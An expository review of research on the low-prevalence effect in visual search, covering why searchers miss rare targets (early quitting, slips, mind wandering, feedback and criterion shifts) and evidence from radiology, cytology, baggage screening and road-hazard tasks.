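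So a lower quitting threshold cannot be the only cause of the low-prevalence effect. It may still matter a good deal wherever searchers decide for themselves when to stop, as radiologists do. Even in the static displays of the first experiment, people answered "absent" about a quarter of a second sooner when targets were rare.

### Knowing too late

Sometimes a searcher presses "absent" and realises a moment later that the target was there. Fleck and Mitroff thought many misses of rare targets might happen this way, and tested the idea by giving searchers a key that reversed their last answer.

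In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Each display had 3 to 18 non-overlapping objects on a white background. Everyone did 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, without feedback. Only ten of the participants could correct their last answer during the next trial.

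| Share of targets missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction allowed, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction allowed, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The first answers were about equally inaccurate in both groups, so the correction key did not make people search more carefully from the start. People with the key used it almost entirely to correct misses, and at 2% prevalence they corrected well over half of them. People without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. After missing a rare target, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next trial than on the trial before the target, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

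In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting people correct themselves greatly reduced the effect of prevalence on errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that correction removed it. The final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. This rise was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily fail to detect a real effect of that size. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves is therefore too strong.

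It's also unclear whether these misses were slips of the finger. A participant might recognise the tool but press the wrong key out of habit. She might also give up too early, decide on "absent" and then spot the tool before the picture disappears or while it is fresh in her memory. Both mistakes look the same once she has corrected them, but the second means her quitting threshold was too low. Wolfe and Van Wert accept that people may make more slips when targets are rare. Their 98% experiment suggests that habit is not the only cause, because giving the same answer repeatedly did not make "present" answers faster.

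Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe then tried the correction key on harder searches in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). The low-prevalence effect persisted despite the key when people searched realistic images of packed luggage. The two results are compatible because the key helps only searchers who realise they have made a mistake. Searchers who notice a hammer among toys and birds will recognise it, but they may look at a knife that is edge-on under a hairdryer and never realise they have missed it.

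Working speed also matters. Participants in the tool experiment answered in under three seconds on average and did 1,400 trials in about 80 minutes. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and read fewer than 100 a day, so hasty key presses are unlikely to explain many of the cancers they miss. Slips are more plausible among baggage screeners, who take only about three to five seconds per bag, but allowing corrections did not remove the effect in luggage searches. Late realisations therefore seem to matter most in fast searches for targets that are easy to recognise.

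### Wandering minds

Looking at one target-free picture after another is boring, and bored people start thinking about other things. This is an old worry about the low-prevalence effect, especially about the experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, because its 1% condition was so long. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) were the first to measure how much of the effect comes from mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they asked people what they had been thinking about.

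Dewis and colleagues recruited 71 people online and kept the data from 60. Everyone looked for a T of a particular colour among Ls and did 1,420 trials, so the conditions were equally long. The T appeared on 10% of trials for 27 participants and on 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else, and assured them that it was fine to answer "something else" if that was true. They gave no feedback on the searches, in case people who had just learned of a mistake blamed it on a lapse of attention.

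When their minds had wandered, people missed more targets and raised more false alarms. The difference in misses was larger in the 10% group. Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of the results that included prevalence, mind wandering or both. Models without mind wandering fitted the misses far worse than the rest, and the best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. Taken literally, this would mean that rarity in itself hardly matters. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the apparent effect of prevalence.

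Dewis and colleagues conclude that low prevalence probably makes people's minds wander, which causes misses, and that it also has some effect of its own. They think mind wandering is unlikely to be the sole cause because the models that included prevalence were usually only slightly worse than the best one, and because mind wandering alone could not easily explain two decades of research.

Their estimates support the more cautious reading. In a model that included both influences, prevalence still had a clear direct effect on how many targets people found (coefficient 0.58, interval 0.37 to 0.80), even though the best-fitting model left that effect out.

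The design may explain part of this contradiction. Each participant worked at only one prevalence, and the models gave each participant a personal baseline. If someone in the 10% group missed many targets, a poor baseline could explain the misses about as well as the prevalence could. Mind wandering varied within each participant, so a personal baseline could not account for its effect. Comparing models this way probably makes prevalence look less important than it is.

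The 10% group reported more mind wandering than the 50% group when the question followed a trial with a target, but there was no clear difference when it followed a trial without one. Targets appeared at random, so people's minds cannot have wandered more just before a display with a target than before one without a target. The discrepancy may be due to chance, since both estimates are imprecise. Or people may have judged their attention partly by how the search had gone, in which case their reports do not cleanly measure what they were thinking before they answered.

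Search times are the biggest difficulty for the idea that rarity causes misses mainly by making minds wander. On displays without a target, people took slightly longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, but they answered sooner when targets were rare. Something else must have shortened these searches, and the obvious candidate is a lower quitting threshold.

Dewis and colleagues suggest that mind wandering leaves people with less attention for the search. This could explain why eye-tracking studies find that people are slow to reach and recognise rare targets, and why people sometimes look straight at a target without noticing it.

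The experiment may understate how much minds wander in long searches. Asking people every few trials whether they are paying attention tends to bring their thoughts back, and Dewis and colleagues think people would have drifted more without the questions. A T is also easy to spot while distracted, but a weapon in a crowded bag may not be. How much mind wandering contributes to misses in real screening is still unknown.

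### What the searcher never sees

If a searcher inspects a target and rejects it, a more lenient criterion would have been enough to find it. If she presses the wrong key, she has judged the target correctly and needs only a chance to correct her answer. But if she gives up early, or the target never stands out enough for her to inspect it, she usually doesn't see it at all, so telling her to report anything doubtful won't help. A searcher whose mind wanders can probably miss a target either by skipping part of the image or by looking at the target without taking it in.

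These failures are hard to tell apart using only hit and false-alarm rates. For example, a searcher might check the items in each 24-item display in random order, accepting 90% of the targets she inspects and mistaking 1% of harmless items for targets. If she inspects 20 items before giving up, she will answer "present" for about 80% of the displays with a target and 18% of those without one. If she inspects only ten, both rates fall, to 43% and 10%.

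The searcher still judges each item by the same standard, but she now finds fewer targets. She also raises fewer false alarms, because she has inspected fewer harmless items that she could mistake for targets. Someone calculating c from these figures would see it rise from about 0 to 0.7 and conclude that she had become much stricter.

The large shift in the criterion that Caruso and colleagues found when they pooled the research may therefore include some early quitting, even though the pooled studies found no reliable change in d′. Early quitting lowers d′ in this example, from 1.7 to 1.1, but bell curves of unequal width can hide such a fall. To find out how much of an image a searcher has covered, researchers need to track her eyes, or at least time her "absent" answers.

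## How searchers come to expect few targets

A searcher who becomes stricter or gives up sooner when targets are rare must first have sensed that they are rare. She may get that sense from the cases she has recently seen, from what other people tell her, or from feedback on her answers.

In many laboratory experiments, people see few targets, hear that targets will be rare and get feedback after every trial, all of which lead them to expect few targets. At work, these influences often don't occur together. A radiologist knows from her training that few of the women she screens have cancer, but she gets little feedback on her own decisions. To predict how many rare targets she will miss, we need to know which influences matter most.

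### Recent cases

In 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley studied how the frequency of signals in training affects people's performance on a later monitoring task. In more recent experiments, Lau and Huang, and then Ishibashi and colleagues, gave people a cue on each trial about whether a target was likely. The cues did not reliably change the effect of prevalence on performance, because people relied more on how often targets had appeared. In these experiments, and in another by Ishibashi and Kita (2014), people also answered "absent" sooner when targets were rare.

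Horowitz concluded from his review of the research that people's sense of prevalence develops over roughly 20 to 50 trials. That is too few to measure a very low prevalence. At 0.3%, about the rate of cancer in breast screening, 86% of runs of 50 cases contain no target. A searcher who went only by her last 50 cases usually couldn't tell whether targets were rare or absent, and a single target would make them seem several times as common as they are.

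Recent cases seem to have a lasting influence only if the searcher finds out what was in them. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a phone app on which people label medical images for prizes. The 803 participants, who ranged from novices to doctors, judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. In each block of 80 pictures, either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and participants got feedback either after every picture or not at all.

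After a block with feedback, people were stricter in the next block if melanomas had been rare and more lenient if they had been common. These shifts were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the time between blocks made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one.

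### What people hear about prevalence

Cox and colleagues showed in 2021 that people's expectations about how rare targets are can substantially change how they search. But telling people the prevalence may have little further effect once they have some experience of their own.

An eye-tracking experiment compared telling searchers the prevalence with leaving them to learn it as they searched. Seventeen people looked for a symmetrical T among lopsided ones, at prevalences from 10% to 90%. In some sessions the experimenters announced the exact prevalence before each block of 80 trials. In others they said only that the number of targets would vary between blocks. Everyone got feedback after each trial.

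Knowing the prevalence made people stricter when it was 10% and more lenient when it was 90%. At 10%, it probably just let them adjust sooner, because the researchers found no clear difference between the first half of the announced blocks and the second half of the unannounced ones. So about 40 trials with feedback were roughly as informative as being told the prevalence. The researchers found only weak evidence that knowing the prevalence changed how long people searched before answering "absent", and no evidence that it changed how many items they inspected.

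Experiments with radiologists have kept the images the same and changed only what the radiologists were told about them. Reed and colleagues found in 2011 that stating a false prevalence did not affect how accurately radiologists reported lung nodules. In 2014 they found that radiologists who expected more abnormalities took longer and looked at more places, especially on normal images. Littlefair and colleagues led three groups of radiologists to expect different amounts of disease in the same chest X-rays. Those who expected more disease searched for longer and raised more false alarms, but the detection rate did not change significantly, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025).

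A more lenient criterion should raise both the false alarm rate and the detection rate, so it is a little odd that only the false alarm rate changed. Perhaps radiologists who search a healthy image for longer find more harmless shadows that they could mistake for disease. But these studies used few images, so a modest change in the detection rate would be easy to miss. Horowitz suggested that the radiologists may also have seen too few images to form a firm expectation.

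Stated prevalence had a clearer effect in an experiment by Trueblood and colleagues (2021). Novices and experts sorted pictures of blood cells into normal cells and blasts, which are abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Before each block, the experimenters said how common blasts would be. Both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast when they heard that blasts were rare, even though they received no feedback.

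Trueblood and colleagues also fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a limit for "blast" or a limit for "normal". When blasts were rare, novices mostly started closer to "normal", as if they leaned towards that answer before looking at the cell. Experts mostly changed how they evaluated the cell, so that the same picture gave them more evidence for "normal". The two groups may become equally strict for different reasons.

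Warning people about the low-prevalence effect may not reduce it. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. In one experiment, drivers missed 37% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 57% at 1%. Half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events and should look out for them, but the warning made no significant difference. Each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% condition, and each group had only 16 drivers, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

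### When rarity makes people more lenient

In some tasks, people report more doubtful cases when targets become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students judged whether each dot was blue, without feedback. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue. The students for whom blue dots stayed common did not change their judgments.

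As the members of a category become rare, people's criterion becomes more lenient instead of stricter, and they widen the category to include things they used to leave out. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change.

The result held when the experimenters told people that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked them to keep their idea of blue constant, and when they paid them to do so. It also held for more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. However, Ammalainen and Eppinger report in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that older adults may not show the effect.

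Levari and colleagues think people judge things by comparing them with others they have seen recently. A bluish-purple dot looks bluer after a long run of purple dots than after a mixture of purple and blue ones. By the same logic, a radiologist who had seen only healthy lungs for a week might find a slightly odd shadow more suspicious than usual.

### Why feedback might reverse the effect

Most experiments on the low-prevalence effect give people feedback, while Levari and colleagues gave none. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this explained the opposite results. They had people judge whether dots were blue or purple, once with feedback after every trial and once without, and analysed 51 people's answers. Both times, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range, but only a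 tenth of the next 400 did. When blue dots became rare, people became stricter about calling a dot blue with feedback and more lenient without it, while their d′ hardly changed.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a woman misjudges 10% of the blue dots and 10% of the other dots. In 100 trials at 50% prevalence, she answers "blue" 50 times, with five misses and five false alarms. If she judges the same way at 10% prevalence, she answers "blue" 18 times, with one miss and nine false alarms.

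With feedback, she learns that nine of her ten mistakes are false alarms, so she starts calling fewer dots blue. Schwark and colleagues similarly proposed that people try to keep misses and false alarms about equal. Without feedback, she notices only that she answers "blue" much less often than before. If she doesn't realise that blue dots have become rarer, she may think she has become too strict and start calling more dots blue to compensate.

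This explains the reversal but does not easily fit one of the original results. The students who were told that blue dots would definitely become rarer had no reason to blame themselves for answering "blue" less often, yet they still widened the category. Comparison with recent dots may therefore play a part. Feedback could counteract that effect, because people also learn from it which dots the experimenters count as blue. That would stop the category from widening, but it would not explain why people become stricter than they were at the start.

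Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people and a range of shapes from bumpy to rounded. With feedback, people again became stricter when the rounded shapes were rare. Without feedback, they became more lenient only if they had not yet done the part with feedback. Those who had done that part first kept the strict criterion they had ended it with, even when rounded shapes became common again.

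When targets were rare and people got feedback in these experiments, they sometimes rejected even the bluest dots and the roundest shapes, which a stricter standard for what counts as a target does not seem to explain. People also answered slightly faster when targets were rare, so Lyu and colleagues suggest that haste caused some of these misses.

### Cells, skin and bones

People can easily shift the border between blue and purple dots because the colour scale has no natural one, whereas a blood cell either is a blast or isn't, even if it can be hard to tell. In 2025 Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback matters as much when people classify blood cells, and whether it matters for those who do this for a living.

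The analysis covered 25 novices, who first had some training, and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. Each participant sorted 360 pictures with feedback and 360 without, some starting with feedback and others without it. In each set, half of the first 120 pictures showed a blast cell, as did 20% of the remaining 240. Participants were not told the prevalence.

With feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rare, the professionals less so than the novices. Among the professionals, those who reviewed over 1,000 blood smears a year shifted their criterion much like those who reviewed fewer than 500. Without feedback, the criterion hardly moved in either group:

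| Criterion (c) without feedback | 50% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, no earlier feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices, after the part with feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Professionals, no earlier feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals, after the part with feedback | 0.55 | 0.51 |

None of the changes from left to right is statistically significant. With 9 to 13 people in each row, the experiment could not rule out a small shift in either direction, but it shows no sign of the usual move towards strictness.

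The differences between the rows are more striking. Novices who had just finished the part with feedback, in which blasts ended up rare, began the next part with a criterion of 0.89 and kept it for all 120 trials at 50% prevalence. With a d′ of about 0.8, roughly the novices' average, a searcher with that criterion finds 31% of the blasts, whereas one with a criterion of 0.04 finds 64%. These novices had learned from feedback that blasts were rare, and without it they did not learn that blasts had become common again.

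The professionals were already strict when they arrived, even without feedback in the experiment. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they had learned to expect few blasts, either at work or during their education. That is plausible, but nobody knows how common blasts were in the images they usually see. In large hospitals, machines often do the first sorting, so the technologist gets a set in which abnormal cells are more common than among patients in general.

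Wolfe's skin-lesion data show a similar result with far more people. With feedback, participants were clearly stricter when melanomas were rare. Without it, their average criterion did not differ significantly between high prevalence (0.34) and low prevalence (0.31).

Expertise mattered more in a study of hip X-rays. *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) tested doctors and medical students on sets of 50 images in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture. Participants got no feedback until the end. Radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, who see hip fractures in their daily work, missed 20% of the fractures when they were common and 24% when they were rare. Participants from other fields missed 28% when fractures were common but 25% when they were rare, and their false alarms rose from 28% to 30%.

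This would make sense if the specialists recognised that fractures were rare in one set, while the others doubted their own judgement because they were finding so few. But the evidence is thin, because the set with rare fractures contained only ten fractures. The difference between the two groups' shifts was also only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's shift was significant on its own.

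Studies of identity matching also give mixed results. In some experiments without feedback, people comparing photographs of faces became more lenient when mismatches were rare, but in another they did not change. When fingerprint examiners got feedback, they missed targets more often if targets were rare, but without feedback they showed no effect of prevalence in either direction.

### Road hazards

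Kosovicheva and colleagues ran their road-hazard task with different kinds of feedback, each with a new group of 16 drivers.

| Feedback | Hazards missed at 50% prevalence | Hazards missed at 4% prevalence | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every video | 18% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after single videos | 24% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

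With feedback after every video, the miss rate more than doubled when hazards were rare. Without it, the miss rate rose by only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so the true rise could be zero or as much as ten points, but it is almost certainly smaller than the rise with full feedback.

A reanalysis suggests that there was some effect even without feedback. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these answers with 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each video looked, on a scale from 0 to 1, to estimate how dangerous a video had to look for people to report a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without feedback, and both increases were significant. There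 was no sign that people had widened their idea of a hazard. Caruso and colleagues cite this study as finding a low-prevalence effect only with feedback, but it found a smaller effect without feedback too.

Before the session with rare hazards, however, the experimenters told the drivers without feedback that hazards would be relatively rare. These drivers had also practised with feedback, and every 60 trials they saw their overall percentage of correct answers. Any of this could have made them stricter, so the results probably apply more to people with limited feedback than to people with none. Song and Wolfe suggest instead that the category didn't widen because road scenes vary much more than coloured dots.

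### Searching a whole display

In all of these tasks, people judge one thing or one brief scene. When people have to search a display, they can also miss a target by giving up early, and feedback might matter less. An early indication of feedback's effect on search came from two baggage experiments by Wolfe's group with very similar methods. The prevalence effect was larger in the 2007 experiment, which gave feedback after each trial, than in the 2009 experiment, which did not. But different people took part in the two experiments, and feedback was not the only difference.

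Cox (2026), in a conference abstract titled *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searching with and without feedback. People looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more targets at 20% than at 80%, and answered "absent" sooner on displays without a T. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or in the time they took to answer "absent", but they raised more false alarms at 20%.

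Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change. But if people had simply become more lenient, they should also have missed fewer targets. More false alarms with the same number of misses could mean that people had become worse at telling Ts from Ls, or that they guessed more often. The abstract gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge which explanation is likelier. The study also compared rare targets with very common ones, so some of the difference may come from how people behave at 80% prevalence.

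### Work with little feedback

Most people who search for rare things at work get far less feedback than people in a laboratory, so rarity should increase their misses by less than a typical experiment suggests. Studies using dots, blood cells, skin lesions, road hazards and letters support this, as does the pooled research on visual search. People searching at work may also report harmless things more often than they would if targets were common, but this is less certain. Without feedback, people reliably became more willing to report a target when judging simple colours and shapes, but mostly did not change when judging medical images.

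A searcher without feedback may still know that targets are rare. The people in Trueblood's experiment became stricter just from hearing how rare blasts were, and the professionals in the later experiment were strict from the start. Lyu and colleagues also cite studies in which medical experts missed rare targets more often even without feedback, probably because they knew from their work how uncommon the disease was. Experiments in which people must guess the prevalence may therefore understate how strict an experienced screener is.

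Which mistakes searchers hear about also matters. Drivers who were told only about the hazards they had missed became less strict than those who got full feedback, although they still missed more hazards when these were rare. Airport feedback is skewed the other way. As Wolfe points out, staff open a suspicious bag on the spot, so a screener quickly learns about a false alarm but probably never hears about a weapon she missed.

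A radiologist may learn within weeks that a woman she called back is healthy, but hear about an overlooked cancer only years later, or never. If people adjust their criterion to the mistakes they hear about, this should make her stricter about whom she calls back, even though she gets little feedback overall. Kosovicheva and colleagues did not test feedback on false alarms alone, but they suspect that something similar happens to drivers, who often notice that they braked for nothing and may become less likely to respond to a real hazard.

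## Evidence from radiologists and cytologists

Unlike students looking for a T among Ls, radiologists have years of training and their patients may die if they miss a tumour, so they might have learned to guard against overlooking rare targets. But *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for radiologists, cites estimates that 10% to 30% of breast cancers are misdiagnosed at screening, and that nearly half of all missed cancers are visible on earlier images in hindsight. Dense tissue, small tumours and badly positioned breasts cause some of these misses. To find out how much rarity adds, researchers have to compare how well experts find the same targets when they are rare and when they are common.

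### Known cancers in a clinic's ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe made this comparison in a working clinic (*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, 2013). They chose 50 mammograms showing biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Radiologists had originally passed some of the cancer cases as normal, although the tumour was visible in hindsight.

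Over nine months, the researchers added these cases, under invented names, to the screening workload of a large teaching hospital. Only one of the fourteen breast imaging specialists read each case. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that the radiologists read roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms in the same period. None of them reported recognising a planted case as out of place.

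Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time, half of the cases they read showed cancer, and they knew they were in a study.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 14 | 6 |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. At their laboratory rate, they would have missed about six. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All 15 missed cancers were detectable, because seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

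The six laboratory readers had also read 41% of the planted cases in the clinic, and those readings showed the same pattern, though with less statistical certainty. So the result isn't simply due to these six being better than their colleagues. Memory doesn't explain it either, since the result hardly changed when the researchers excluded every case that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic.

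Planting cases in ordinary work is a stronger design than a laboratory test because the radiologists had their usual expectations about how rare cancer is and believed they were deciding about real patients. These conditions could hardly be reproduced in a laboratory. At the pace of the three-hour session, a radiologist would need about 150 hours to read enough cases to include 50 cancers at 1% prevalence.

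The researchers also fixed the set of cases before either of the readings they compared, which avoids a problem with archives. Hospitals mostly know about the cancers that somebody found, so drawing cases from a radiologist's past work can make that work look better or worse than it was, depending on which cases the researchers pick.

### What the clinic experiment leaves open

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Ideally, the researchers would have raised the prevalence in the clinic itself, but radiologists used to finding cancer in one mammogram out of 300 would have immediately noticed a rate of one in ten.

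Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. That is reasonable, but it covers only effort. A false alarm also had no consequences in the laboratory, whereas in the clinic it meant more tests for a woman who was probably healthy. That difference alone would lead an ideal searcher to report doubtful cases more readily in the laboratory, even at the same prevalence. But a missed cancer had no consequences in the laboratory either, so the overall effect of the setting depends on which mistake the radiologists normally worry about more.

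The gap may also have been too small because the radiologists knew they were being tested. They had agreed to take part in the clinic phase, and whenever one of them tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, she learned that it was planted. These reminders could have made her more careful with the next mammograms.

The false alarm rates help show how much of the gap a stricter criterion could explain. If each group is treated as a single searcher, d′ is about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, while the criterion rises from about −0.3 to 0.2. If only the criterion had changed, by enough to reduce false alarms from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%. Misses rose to 30%, so most of the increase would need another explanation.

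That conclusion depends heavily on the 20% false-alarm rate, which comes from only ten false alarms on 50 normal cases. The data are barely compatible with a true rate in the clinic of about 10%, but at that rate a stricter criterion could account for all of the extra misses. The calculation also assumes that the bell curves for normal and cancer cases are equally wide. If the curve for cancers is wider, as the curve for bags with weapons seems to be, a stricter criterion explains even fewer of the extra misses.

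Stopping the search too soon could well explain the rest. When Reed and colleagues told radiologists how common abnormal chest X-rays would be, the radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image at the lowest stated prevalence and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*. A radiologist reading a batch of screening mammograms might similarly leave parts of the image unsearched. She might also be more tired or distracted than in the laboratory, for reasons unrelated to how rare cancer is. The experiment did not track the radiologists' eyes, so it can't separate these possibilities.

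The experiment is good evidence that a test with many known cancers can greatly overstate the share of cancers a radiologist finds in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that rarity alone caused the difference of 18 percentage points.

### Cells and blood clots

An earlier experiment by the same research group, published in 2011, kept the setting the same and changed the prevalence. It tested cytologists who examine cells for signs of disease in cervical cancer screening. One group in Boston and another in South Wales judged microscope photographs of cells. Abnormal cells appeared in 50% of the photographs at high prevalence and in 2% or 5% at low prevalence.

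| Abnormal cells missed | 50% prevalence | 2% or 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The Boston cytologists rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, while those in South Wales also had to mark where the abnormality was. The two groups saw different photographs, so their miss rates don't show which group was better. But when abnormal cells were rare, the miss rate was 13 percentage points higher in one group and 15 in the other. This makes it more likely that rarity also caused a good part of the 18-point gap in mammography.

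However, the photographs simplified the job. A cytologist normally has to find a few suspicious cells among many on a slide, but here someone had already chosen what she should look at. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rarity affects judgement than of how it affects searching.

Vaccination against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, should make serious abnormalities rarer among the women who are screened. Because of the low-prevalence effect, cytologists may then miss a larger share of the abnormalities that remain, even though there will be fewer to miss.

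Radiologists had shown a similar weakness much earlier, at prevalences that were not especially low. In 1996, Egglin and Feinstein published a study of context bias, their term for the influence of recently seen cases on how a radiologist judges the present one. Six radiologists read the same 24 pulmonary angiograms, X-ray images of the arteries in the lungs, on two occasions at least eight weeks apart. Eight of the 24 showed a blood clot. On one occasion, the researchers mixed the 24 with 16 other angiograms that all showed clots, which raised the prevalence to 60%. On the other, they added 16 without clots, which lowered it to 20%.

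The radiologists found about 75% of the clots in the 24 shared angiograms when most of the other images showed clots, and about 60% when none of the others did. About half of them were randomly assigned to start with each mix of images, so practice is an unlikely cause. With eight clots and six radiologists, the difference is about seven readings out of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction agrees with the later work on mammograms and cells.

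### What an ROC curve cannot show

The best-known contrary result also comes from radiology. In 2003, Gur and colleagues published an experiment in which 14 radiologists read sets of chest images with five different prevalences of lung abnormalities. They found no significant effect of prevalence on the radiologists' performance, which they measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

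To draw such a curve, researchers ask the radiologist to rate how suspicious each image looks, instead of asking only for a yes or no. For each level of suspicion, they calculate what her detection rate and false alarm rate would have been if she had reported every image above that level. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every diseased image looks more suspicious than every healthy one, and 0.5 if the radiologist is guessing. *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* gives the main reason for using this measure, which is that it does not depend on the threshold the radiologist chooses. This is a great advantage when comparing two scanners, but a drawback when testing whether rarity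 has changed the threshold.

An invented example shows why. A radiologist rates five images with a tumour and five without on a scale from 0 to 100, and calls a patient back if the rating is at least 50. When tumours become rare, she rates every image 20 points lower.

| | Tumours common | Tumours rare |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of images with a tumour | 95, 85, 75, 65, 40 | 75, 65, 55, 45, 20 |
| Ratings of images without a tumour | 60, 45, 35, 30, 25 | 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 |
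| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tumours found | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

There are 25 possible pairs of one image with a tumour and one without. The image with the tumour has the higher rating in 23 of them, which gives an area of 0.92. Subtracting 20 points from every rating doesn't change the order of the images, so the area stays the same. But the radiologist now misses two tumours instead of one, because the second tumour's rating has fallen below 50, the threshold at which she calls a patient back. The same would happen if she kept her original ratings and raised the threshold to 70.

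The 2003 result is therefore compatible with a large low-prevalence effect. It suggests that rarity did not make the radiologists much worse at telling diseased lungs from healthy ones, which fits the later finding by Caruso and colleagues that rarity mainly changes the criterion. It doesn't show whether the radiologists would have missed more disease in practice. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) object to the area under the ROC curve on similar grounds, because it ignores how common the disease is and how the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm.

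The low-prevalence effect can still change the area, however. If rarity made radiologists stop searching before they reached some of the tumours, those images would tend to get low ratings, and the area should shrink. It did not change significantly, which is some evidence against early quitting in that experiment, though a small change could have gone undetected.

### When rarity had the opposite effect

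In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the ratings from the 2003 experiment and found that prevalence had changed the radiologists' confidence. Evans and colleagues describe the change as consistent with a shift in the criterion.

But the difference seems to go in the wrong direction for a low-prevalence effect. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the radiologists were more confident that an abnormality was present in the sets where abnormalities were rarer. If they had kept the same cut-off for calling a patient back, they would have found more of the rare abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. This looks more like the widening of a category that Levari and colleagues found with coloured dots. That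 would make sense if the radiologists got no feedback and did not realise how rare the abnormalities were.

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, also did not find the usual low-prevalence effect. Ten radiologists and a group of novices looked for three types of lesion, with prevalences ranging from 2% to 40%, in four sessions of 500 trials each. Novices missed about the same share of each type, while radiologists missed a larger share of the most common type than of the others.

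An experiment with several targets is a special case, because the searcher can't assume an image is probably normal just because one type of lesion is rare. Radiologists also know which lesions are dangerous and may look harder for those. The result still shows that they don't automatically miss the rarest lesion most often. A lesion's clinical importance may affect detection more than how often it has appeared in the past hour.

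### When the test is harder than the job

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by Gur's group, reports that nine experienced radiologists read mammograms significantly better in the clinic than in a test (p = 0.035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic. In the test, they reread mammograms from their clinical work, mixed with others that none of the nine had read in the clinic. Both sets contained extra cancers. The researchers compared the test decisions with those made in the clinic about the same images. The result suggests that rarity is not the only difference between a test and real work, because rarity alone should lead radiologists to find more cancers in a test, where cancers are common.

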